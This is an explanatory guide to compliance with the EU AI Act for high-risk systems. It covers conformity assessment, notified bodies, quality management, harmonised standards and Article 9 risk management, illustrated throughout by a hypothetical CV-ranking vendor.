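Some manufacturers can assess their own products instead of using a third party. Toy law, for example, allows this if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The amended Article 43 makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. But a manufacturer whose toy contains high-risk AI keeps this option only by also applying standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Section 2, which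 it cannot do until the AI standards are complete. The scan-reading company must use a notified body whichever standards it follows, because medical device law requires one for its type of software.

A system can fall under both annexes, for instance a medical device that also infers a patient's emotions. Its provider follows the medical device procedure and does not need a separate biometric assessment.

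### Machinery

In 2026 the EU moved the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. So a company that makes an industrial robot with an AI safety component will use the assessment procedures in the Machinery Regulation.

As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the requirements move to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

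Robot makers gain a single set of rules, but they can't prepare fully until the Commission has written it. The Parliament or the Council could also object to the text. In the meantime, manufacturers can design to the AI Act's standards as these appear. Products that meet those standards will be presumed to conform to the corresponding machinery requirements until machinery has AI standards of its own.

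In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called for all sectors with existing product safety rules to move to Section B. Lawmakers moved only machinery, so medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act.

### How a body qualifies

Each member state has a notifying authority, which examines organisations that want to assess AI systems, designates those that qualify, and notifies the Commission and other member states. A designation covers only certain types of system. To define them, the EU added Annex XIV, which contains three sets of codes:

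- **AIP codes** identify the product law, such as AIP 0111 for medical devices.
- **AIB codes** identify the kind of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition.
- **AIH codes** identify the technology, such as systems that process images and video (AIH 0204) or generative AI (AIH 0301).

An assessor for the scan-reading software would apply for codes AIP 0111 and AIH 0204, and an assessor for the emotion-recognition software would apply for AIH 0204 and AIB 0203. Recruitment has no code, so a company that offers the CV vendor an "AI Act certificate" is selling a voluntary certificate, even if the company is a notified body for other products.

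Many of the bodies likely to apply for designation under the AI Act already assess products under other EU laws. Where the product law provides for it, they can seek designation under both laws through a single application and examination. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and it can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

Bodies already approved under product law can also assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act. To do so, they need evidence that the authority that approved them checked certain AI Act conditions, including that they are independent and have enough staff with relevant knowledge of AI. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

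It is unclear what happens to bodies whose applications are still pending on that date. Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but does not say that the interim power ends then. However, a recital of the 2026 amendment describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If a court followed the recital, the power would expire about six months before the rules for products apply. A manufacturer planning an assessment in spring 2028 should ask its assessor whether it expects to be fully designated by then.

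Systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision follow a different procedure if they need a third-party assessment. For example, a developer that built an emotion-recognition product on its own general-purpose model would apply to the Commission, which would entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The developer would not choose that body but would still pay it directly.

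### How many bodies exist

It is unclear how many bodies have been designated under the AI Act, and there may still be none. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of them, which a provider should check for the codes that match its product. Announcements by assessment companies are a poor substitute for the list because they often concern accreditation rather than designation.

Accreditation confirms a company's competence and can support its application to become a notified body, but only designation and notification make it one. DEKRA, a large testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometric AI systems, and called itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* overstated this by describing DEKRA as officially authorised to carry out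 the assessments. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, obtained a temporary accreditation from the same council on 24 March.

In October 2025, *Euro Roundup* reported that Team-NB, an association of medical device assessors, thought a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025). In its later statement, Team-NB says designation can begin only after the EU and member states have adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and assess the devices. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the deadline and says the late standards will make each assessment more complicated.

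Team-NB's members have an interest in easier designation, but lawmakers themselves cited delays in setting up national assessment frameworks when they postponed the high-risk rules. In its November 2025 proposal for the amendment (available in the IPEX database of parliamentary documents), the Commission planned guidelines on the competences and designation of notified bodies.

### Cost and time

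Published cost estimates differ widely, mainly because they cover different things. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500.

Those figures left out the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be misleading. Ben Mueller, who wrote a competing study for the Center for Data Innovation, included it and said that setting up a system costs hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission's assumption may suit a medical device manufacturer, which needs a quality system anyway, but it suits a young software company much less well.

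More recent figures are closer to Mueller's. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission estimates that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system would spend up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. DIGITALEUROPE also cites studies that put the initial cost at €600,000, including certification and staff, or 30–40% of profit. That percentage implies an annual profit of €1.5 million to €2 million, and a less profitable company would lose a larger share. DIGITALEUROPE was lobbying for lighter rules when it published these numbers, and the first two are upper limits.

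The CV vendor has a turnover of €12 million, so €319,000 would be about 2.7% of a year's revenue and €150,000 about 1.3%. If it budgets from the €600,000 figure, it should first subtract the certification costs, because internal control requires no certificate. Most of its spending would go on staff time, testing and the quality system.

As a smaller company, the CV vendor can use a simplified form for its technical documentation. It can also simplify parts of its quality system if it has no partner or linked enterprises. Any notified body involved must accept the simplified form, take the provider's size into account, and avoid unnecessary burdens without lowering the level of protection.

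Notified bodies have no track record under the Act, so there is little evidence on how long an assessment will take. Biometric systems have the tightest schedule. If designation begins in early 2027, as Team-NB expects for medical bodies, the emotion-recognition provider will have at most eleven months to find a designated body and pass its assessment before 2 December 2027. Authorities can allow a system onto the market while its assessment is under way, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. Market research would not qualify. Without a certificate, the provider could keep selling an existing version under the exemption for older systems, but it could not launch a new one.

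## Quality management and the European standards

Every assessment route for a high-risk system involves the provider's quality management system, which is the company's written policies, procedures and responsibilities for building and maintaining its products. The duty applies to the organisation, so a vendor with three high-risk products can cover them all with one quality management system.

### What Article 17 requires

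Article 17, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, lists thirteen elements. For each one, an auditor asks for a procedure, a record that someone followed it, and the name of the person responsible. For the CV vendor, the main items might look like this:

| Element | Procedure | Record | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy, including changes | How staff decide whether an update is a substantial modification | The decision on the last change of language model, dated before release | Compliance manager |
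| Design, testing and validation | Which tests to run, when, and which results block a release | A test report that names the model version | Lead engineer |
| Technical specifications | Which standards the vendor follows, and what it does where none exists | The reasons for each substitute method | Compliance manager |
| Data management | How staff obtain, label, store and delete data | The origin of the 3,600 test applications and the permission to use them | Data lead |
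| Monitoring and serious incidents | Who receives complaints and who decides whether to notify an authority | The complaints log, with the action taken on each entry | Head of customer support |
| Resources and supply | What happens if the supplier withdraws its language model | The supplier's notice and the tests of the replacement | Lead engineer |
| Accountability | Who answers for each of the other elements | Minutes of management reviews | Chief executive |

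The system must also include the risk management process, record-keeping, and arrangements for dealing with authorities and customers.

A written procedure is weak evidence by itself because companies can buy templates. An auditor can often spot a template because it assigns tasks to job titles that don't exist in the company. Records are harder to fake if the auditor chooses a single release and follows it from the first proposal to delivery to the customer. An approval dated after the release suggests that someone wrote the paperwork later. The auditor should also ask each owner whether they could delay a release and whether they ever have.

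Like manufacturers of regulated products, banks and other financial institutions can build on their existing systems. Complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law counts as meeting most of Article 17, but they still have to follow its requirements on risk management, monitoring and serious incidents.

### Smaller firms and AI literacy

Article 17 lets a provider scale its quality system to its size, as long as the system keeps the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. In a company of 60 people, one manager can be responsible for several elements of the system, and a procedure can be two pages long, but the company can't use its small number of engineers as a reason to skip the bias test.

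Article 63 goes further and allows simplified compliance with some elements, which the Commission is to specify in guidelines. The article originally covered only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to all small and medium-sized enterprises, including the CV vendor. The simplification does not apply to the requirements for the product itself, or to the duties to monitor it and report serious incidents.

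The same amendment softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff and others who operate systems on their behalf. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as an "obligation of means", meaning that a company has to make an effort but need not prove that anyone reached a particular level.

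An auditor would therefore look for a record of what training the vendor offered and to whom. Support staff who explain rankings to recruiters need different training than engineers do. The softer duty will matter less to employers once the high-risk rules apply, because Article 26 requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### How a standard gains legal effect

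Article 17 tells the provider to have test procedures but doesn't say what a good one looks like. European standards are meant to fill in such detail. A standard has to pass through four stages before it has any legal effect under the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For AI it did so in May 2023 and replaced the request in June 2025, after the Act had become law.
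2. Experts write the standard. Two of the bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and outsiders can comment on drafts during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against its request and the Act.
4. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity begins only at the fourth stage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. So if a vendor followed the standard, an inspector who doubted its quality system would have to show where that system fell short of Article 17.

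EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, was the first standard approved under the AI Act, in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). It was on sale by late July but had no legal effect until the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert records the publication date as 14 October.

After a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not meet the legal requirements. The Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it, so a provider that relies on the standard should check the current entry in the Official Journal as well as its own copy of the text.

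National standards bodies sell the standards, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must therefore disclose them once their references are in the Official Journal.

### What EN 18286 covers and omits

The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), follows the life of a product, from identifying the legal requirements and assigning responsibility, through design, testing and data, to suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents. Like Article 17, it lets a provider take its size into account and build on an existing quality system.

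Annex ZA, at the back of the standard, matches provisions of the AI Act with the standard's clauses. An auditor should read it first, because the presumption of conformity extends only to the provisions that the standard covers. For EN 18286, these are the organisational duties in Article 17. They do not include the Section 2 requirements, such as human oversight, so a vendor that follows every clause still has to prove by other means that its CV-ranking tool meets those requirements.

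Following the draft quality management standard doesn't prove that a product meets the Act's requirements. This is easy to miss because the draft defines "quality" broadly, as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and a quality system must aim at all of them. For example, the quality system must include a process for managing risk, but a separate standard is to describe how to manage it.

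A standard can also contain material the law does not require. The draft has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 does not mention. Its Annex A describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", meaning a company can conform to the standard without following it.

### The standards still missing

According to EPRS, the standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025. The table gives the status of each standard in October 2026. The standards' numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

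| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Reference published 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
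| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The CV-ranking tool reads text, so the computer vision standard will not help its vendor. The closest match on the Luxembourg list is ISO/IEC 23282, an international project on evaluating language-processing systems, which was also unfinished in July.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission says they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The work is harder because the standards depend on one another. According to Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the June 2025 dataset draft refers readers to the cybersecurity standard for poisoned data (data an attacker has altered to corrupt a model) and to the bias standard for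 correcting skewed data. If those links remain, a provider may be unable to apply the dataset standard fully until the other two exist.

The 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" for products that fall under both the AI Act and product-safety law. But these are to build on the harmonised AI standards, most of which don't exist yet.

### What a provider can use in the meantime

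Harmonised standards are voluntary, so their absence does not stop a provider from complying. Article 17 requires the provider to explain in its quality system how it will meet any Section 2 requirement that harmonised standards do not fully cover. The CV vendor must currently do this for every Section 2 requirement.

A vendor can borrow from the drafts or from published international standards. ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, for example, deals with unwanted bias in classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). Scoring each application resembles regression, but the vendor would have to explain why the standard's methods suit a ranking. None of these texts gives a presumption of conformity. A vendor that uses a draft should record which version it followed, because the final text may differ.

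Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications as a fallback for harmonised standards. According to activeMind.legal's copy of the article, the Commission may do so if the standards bodies have refused its request or missed the deadline, or if their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights or do not comply with the request. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none due within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which puts more pressure on it than a voluntary standard would.

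In February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning any common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials gave EU lawmakers a similar answer. Guidance would help a vendor choose a method but would not shift the burden of proof.

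### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

Many companies hold or are considering a certificate under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission assessed the standard for use under Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, citing fundamental differences from the Act in its concept of risk and overall objective.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which the organisation judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose the CV vendor's tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men and no customer has noticed. The risk to the vendor's business may look small, although the tool is already harming applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also asks organisations to assess effects on individuals, so a careful company could find the problem under either standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations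 more freedom to decide which risks to accept, whereas EN 18286 ties the quality management system to the provider's duties under the Act.

The work a company has done for ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful. An annex to EN 18286 compares the two standards, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* suggests that certified companies use the annex to map their existing system to the Act. The vendor could probably reuse much of its material on training, document control and internal audits. It would be more likely to need new procedures for conformity assessment and for reporting serious incidents to authorities.

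Meeting either standard does not show that a particular system complies. An auditor of a management system examines, usually by sampling, whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires the lead engineer to review a bias test before each release. The engineer reviews a test that shows a large gap between men and women, writes "acceptable" and signs it. The record is complete and the engineer followed the procedure, but the tool may still discriminate.

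A certificate can also mislead customers if it covers only one office or department, or was issued before the vendor changed its language model. A customer should ask for the scope statement and for test results from the version it is buying. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the competence of certifiers.

### Should private bodies settle questions about rights?

The standards bodies are private organisations, and their standards will affect how companies treat job applicants, patients and benefit claimants. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that standards with legal effect should be as open as laws are expected to be, that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public should know whom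 the experts represent. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that one of JTC 21's meetings took place in Microsoft's Dublin office, though a university hosted the next plenary.

The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also pointed to a JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' affiliations and cannot see them on the committee's platform. An "independent" may also be a consultant with corporate clients, and a headcount is little guide to who has time to write drafts. Consumer, environmental, small-business and trade union organisations receive EU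 funding for standards work but still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

Organisations representing smaller firms and consumers help write the standards, which is better evidence that large companies do not control everything. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

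The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and concluding that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. But the headline of its announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), was about the request for more openness. The Court of Justice has not decided whether the public may see the minutes and lists of participants, a point the Ombudsman had raised with the Commission in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

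The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not resolve the underlying objection. That objection is weak for a standard on log formats but much stronger for one on bias, because the Act does not say how large a difference between groups is acceptable. If a standard set a limit, a committee of experts would have decided a question that elected lawmakers left open, and authorities would have to presume that the answer was right. If it prescribed only a procedure, each provider would choose its own limit. Rejected applicants keep some protection in both cases, because they can still sue under equality law, where the AI Act's presumption does not apply.

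### Did the missing standards justify the postponement?

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, arguing that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, thousands of companies would each have to devise and defend their own methods, and small firms would find this hardest. Inspectors would also lack shared criteria, so two countries might judge the same tool differently.

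One argument against the postponement is that providers can meet the Act's requirements without standards. The Commission could also have used common specifications as a fallback but chose not to, though writing them would have taken time too. The postponement lasts 16 months for Annex III systems, so people assessed by a recruitment tool go without the Act's protections for high-risk uses during that time. It may also weaken the incentive to finish the standards on time, because some of the companies that help write them benefit when the rules apply later.

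The argument for delay is strongest for biometric systems, whose providers in August 2026 had no complete set of standards and few, if any, notified bodies to assess their systems. It is weaker for the CV vendor, which must use internal control whether or not standards exist. The vendor could not be sure what would satisfy an inspector, but it could have tested its tool for bias and documented the results. Lawmakers could have postponed the rules only for systems that needed an outside assessment, although companies in the other Annex III areas would then have had to comply without standards.

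The Commission first proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman notes. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will now apply even if the remaining standards are late again. The CV vendor therefore needs to have its own method for each Section 2 requirement ready before December 2027, and can compare these methods with the standards as they appear.

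## Assessing risks to people

Risk management is the first requirement for which the CV vendor needs a method of its own. Under Article 9 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider of a high-risk system must find out how the system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and repeat the work throughout the system's life. The fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, which for job applicants include equal treatment, data protection and the freedom to choose an occupation.

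### The steps in Article 9

The procedure has five steps, and the last leads back to the first:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Choose measures in a fixed order: remove or reduce the risk through design, control what design cannot remove, then inform and train the deployer.
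4. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
5. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from actual use.

The vendor can identify risks by going through its tool stage by stage. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, distinguish five stages in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Software extracts facts from the CV and the job description, converts them into a form it can compare, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. A recruiter then decides. An error in the first stage carries through to all the others.

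The vendor also needs to know which rights to consider. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, and that few are aware of the range of rights affected. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers who apply for EU funding, gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). A vendor could use those examples as a checklist, though the note is not official guidance.

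Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An employer's decision to pay low wages therefore does not belong in the provider's risk register. This limit probably does not exclude a bias that the provider cannot correct, though a provider might argue that it does. Excluding such a bias would exempt the risks that are hardest to reduce, and would be hard to reconcile with the duty to judge the system's overall remaining risk.

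The wording on misuse is also inconsistent. Article 9(2)(d) ties risk management measures to risks found under intended use, while Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. A vendor that relied on the narrower wording could record that recruiters misuse its rankings and then do nothing about it, though an inspector is unlikely to accept that.

The order of the measures prevents a provider from responding to every problem with just a warning. If the tool gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, the vendor should first try to change the scoring so that breaks have no effect. If that only partly works, it can send the affected CVs to a recruiter without a score. Telling recruiters about the weakness comes last, because this works only if busy people remember it. FRA similarly warns that human oversight alone is not enough.

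The provider must also consider how its measures affect one another. Removing dates from CVs may reduce bias against people with career breaks, but it also takes away information a recruiter would use to check a score.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance, so that it cannot choose a pass mark to fit the results. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters for this tool if customers use it to recruit apprentices.

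An auditor can compare the dates in the register with the release history to check whether the vendor repeats the procedure. If the vendor has replaced its language model twice without changing any entry, it has probably not reassessed the risks.

### How this differs from corporate risk management

Most companies already keep a risk register, but it usually lists threats to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A company can deal with these by buying insurance, making customers accept liability in a contract, or deciding it can afford the loss. None of these measures gets an interview for a job applicant whom a hiring tool ranked too low, even if an insurer pays the vendor's legal costs.

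The two approaches also estimate likelihood differently. Rejected applicants seldom learn how an employer compared them with others, so few complain. A vendor that uses the number of complaints to estimate the likelihood of discrimination is therefore estimating its own likelihood of getting caught.

Article 9(10) allows providers that already have risk management duties under other EU laws, such as medical device makers, to combine those procedures with the ones the AI Act requires. The CV vendor could likewise keep a single register, as long as it rates harm to applicants separately from harm to the business.

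### Three entries in the vendor's register

The entries below use four levels (low, medium, high and very high) for severity and likelihood. The first two concern intended use and the third concerns misuse. Each entry would be a row in a spreadsheet but is a column here so that the text fits.

| | Misread CVs | Lower scores for women | Rejection by rank alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The software misses jobs or qualifications in CVs with unusual layouts | The language model favours wording and career patterns more common among men | A recruiter rejects everyone below 20th place without reading their CVs |
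| **Harm** | Qualified applicants lose the chance of an interview | Qualified women lose interviews because of their sex | Applicants lose interviews over small differences in score that nobody has checked |
| **Who is affected** | People with non-standard CVs, including some disabled applicants and some trained abroad | Women, especially those who have taken career breaks | Everyone below the cut-off |
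| **Severity** | High | Very high | High |
| **Likelihood before measures** | Medium | High | High |
| **Measure** | Improve the extraction; send unclear CVs to a recruiter without a score | Change the scoring and retest; block the release if the gap exceeds a limit set beforehand | Remove the bulk-reject button; require recruiters to open a CV before rejecting it; train them |
| **Evidence** | Comparison of extracted facts with the original CVs, including unusual layouts | Bias test on the 3,600 applications | Trial with recruiters; logs showing which CVs they opened |
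| **Remaining risk** | Severity high, likelihood low: some errors look plausible, so the tool does not flag them | Severity very high, likelihood medium: the test set may not resemble a particular customer's applicants | Severity high, likelihood medium: a recruiter can open a CV without reading it |

Each cause is specific enough for an engineer to test. If an entry gave the cause as "bias", nobody would know what to change. The measures mostly reduce likelihood and leave severity unchanged, because losing an interview is just as bad for the applicant when it happens less often.

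The entries also affect one another. If the software misreads a CV, the applicant gets a low score, and a recruiter who rejects by rank alone will never notice the mistake. The provider has to judge the overall risk as well as each entry, because the overall risk can be unacceptable even if each entry looks tolerable by itself.

### Why multiplying severity by likelihood can mislead

Many companies number the levels of severity and likelihood, then multiply the two numbers to rank their risks. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the two but does not require multiplication. The numbers show only the order of the levels. "Very high" severity is worse than "medium", but nobody has measured it to be twice as bad. Choosing different numbers in the same order can therefore change which risk ranks first.

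Suppose risk A is a fault that would shut out nearly all blind applicants but is unlikely to occur. Risk B is a common fault that gives recruiters an incomplete work history, though they usually notice the omission.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Score if severity runs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score if severity runs 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very high | Low (1) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| B | Medium | High (3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

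Risk B comes first on one scale and risk A on the other, although nothing about the tool has changed.

An average likelihood can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from people trained abroad, and its CV-screening tool misreads 80 of those 100 CVs and 20 of the rest. The overall error rate is 1%, which a company might call low, but the rate is 80% for applicants trained abroad and about 0.2% for everyone else.

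In the method Rijo describes, the assessor rates each right separately on a four-level scale, taking into account the probability and seriousness of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of undoing it. The assessor doesn't average these ratings into a single score, so excellent data security can't make up for discrimination.

Two people may mean different things by a rating such as "high", so the vendor should define each level in advance and use measured figures, such as error rates for each group, wherever it has them. It can still sort its list by priority, as long as it doesn't overlook a risk of very severe harm because someone considers it unlikely.

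### Who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges or by what criterion. Under internal control, the vendor decides first. It has a reason to stop reducing risk early, because it pays for any further reduction while applicants bear the harm. A market surveillance authority can later disagree, and a court can overrule the authority. The draft European standard on risk management covers risks to fundamental rights, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but the standard is unfinished and may not settle what counts as acceptable.

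Legal scholars disagree about how much a provider must do. Suppose that a fault in the CV-ranking tool costs 20 qualified applicants an interview each year, and that correcting it would cost €40,000 a year. Three possible criteria give different answers:

- **Cost-benefit analysis** requires a measure only if it prevents more harm than it costs. If a lost interview counts as €1,000 of harm, the correction is worth €20,000 and the vendor can leave the fault alone. At €3,000 it is worth €60,000 and the vendor must make the correction.
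- **"As low as reasonably practicable"**, a test familiar from industrial safety, requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A cost of twice the benefit would probably not be enough to excuse the vendor.
- **"As far as possible"** requires the correction whatever it costs, if it can be done.

Schneeberger, Hötzendörfer and Tschohl argue that the Act leaves room for cost-benefit analysis, as does Chamberlain. The Commission's 2021 proposal called for providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but lawmakers dropped that wording and limited the duty to identify risks to reasonably foreseeable ones. Supporters of this reading add that a stricter test would make companies spend more on precautions than they are worth, and that the Act also aims to support innovation.

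There is also evidence against reading the Act as allowing cost-benefit analysis. The Parliament proposed an explicit reasonableness test for remaining risk, but the final text does not contain it. Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", a limit set by engineering rather than cost. Those who favour cost-benefit analysis reply that this phrase only expresses a preference for solving problems in the design. Ebers thinks the final text generally rules out weighing a system's usefulness against its risks, while Fernández leaves the question to the technical standards.

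Cost-benefit analysis is also difficult in hiring because someone has to put a price on a lost interview, and that price can determine the result. Some scholars therefore propose a hybrid in which costs guide ordinary choices, but safeguards for fundamental rights limit what a provider may trade away. This approach suits the CV-ranking tool best. The vendor could use costs to choose between two ways of reading unusual CVs, but not to justify discrimination that equality law forbids, whatever it records in its register.

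Another dispute is how strictly an authority should review the decision afterwards. Once someone has been harmed, the risk tends to look more obvious than it did at the time. One proposal borrows the "business judgment rule" from company law, under which courts generally do not second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith. An authority would then judge how the provider reached its decision, not just the outcome. This would protect careful companies from hindsight, but it could also protect a company that made a bad decision and documented it well.

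Whichever view prevails, the vendor needs a record of who accepted the risk, which further measures they considered, what those would have cost, and why they did not reduce the risk further. That person should be able to delay a release and should not earn a bonus from sales. The vendor could also ask applicants or an equality body for their view before deciding. Article 9 does not require this, but otherwise the people who bear the remaining risk have no say in accepting it.

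### The NIST framework as a voluntary method

Vendors with American customers may already use the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as voluntary and says that more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, dates it to 26 January 2023.

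That version, 1.0, still appears to be current. NIST says a revision is in progress, and *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), which compares the framework with another set of controls and was last checked on 10 November, still uses version 1.0.

The framework has four functions, which correspond roughly to duties under the AI Act:

| NIST function | What the organisation does | Closest duty in the AI Act |
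|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assigns responsibilities and sets policies | Quality management (Article 17) |
| Map | Describes the system, its context and its possible effects | Identifying risks (Article 9) |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | Estimating risks and testing (Article 9) |
| Manage | Sets priorities and acts on the risks | Choosing measures and judging what remains (Article 9) |

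The CV vendor could therefore reuse much of its NIST work in its Article 9 file. But the framework covers harm to organisations as well as to people, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so it does not supply the criterion missing from Article 9. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

A vendor can't foresee everything about how a particular employer will use its tool. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they use any system listed in Annex III except one for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness,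 or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Ordinary private employers don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. A city council that uses a CV-ranking tool must do one, but a supermarket chain using the same tool for similar office jobs doesn't have to, even though applicants face the same risks. A private hospital that provides public healthcare probably has to do one even when it is only hiring accountants, because the requirement depends on the type of organisation using the tool.

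The assessment has six elements. For the council, they might look like this:

| Element | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | To order applications for office jobs before two recruiters read them |
| Period and frequency | For one year, whenever a vacancy attracts more than 100 applications |
| People affected | All applicants, including many who apply in a second language |
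| Specific risks of harm | The risks the vendor has disclosed, plus a local one: the vendor has not tested applications written in a second language |
| Human oversight | The recruiters' names, training and authority to depart from the ranking |
| Measures if harm occurs | Who suspends the tool, who rereads rejected applications, and how applicants can complain |

Assessing the risks in the fourth row depends partly on information from the provider, so a provider that leaves a known weakness out of its instructions makes its customers' assessments less reliable. The council can add information the provider doesn't have, such as who lives in the city.

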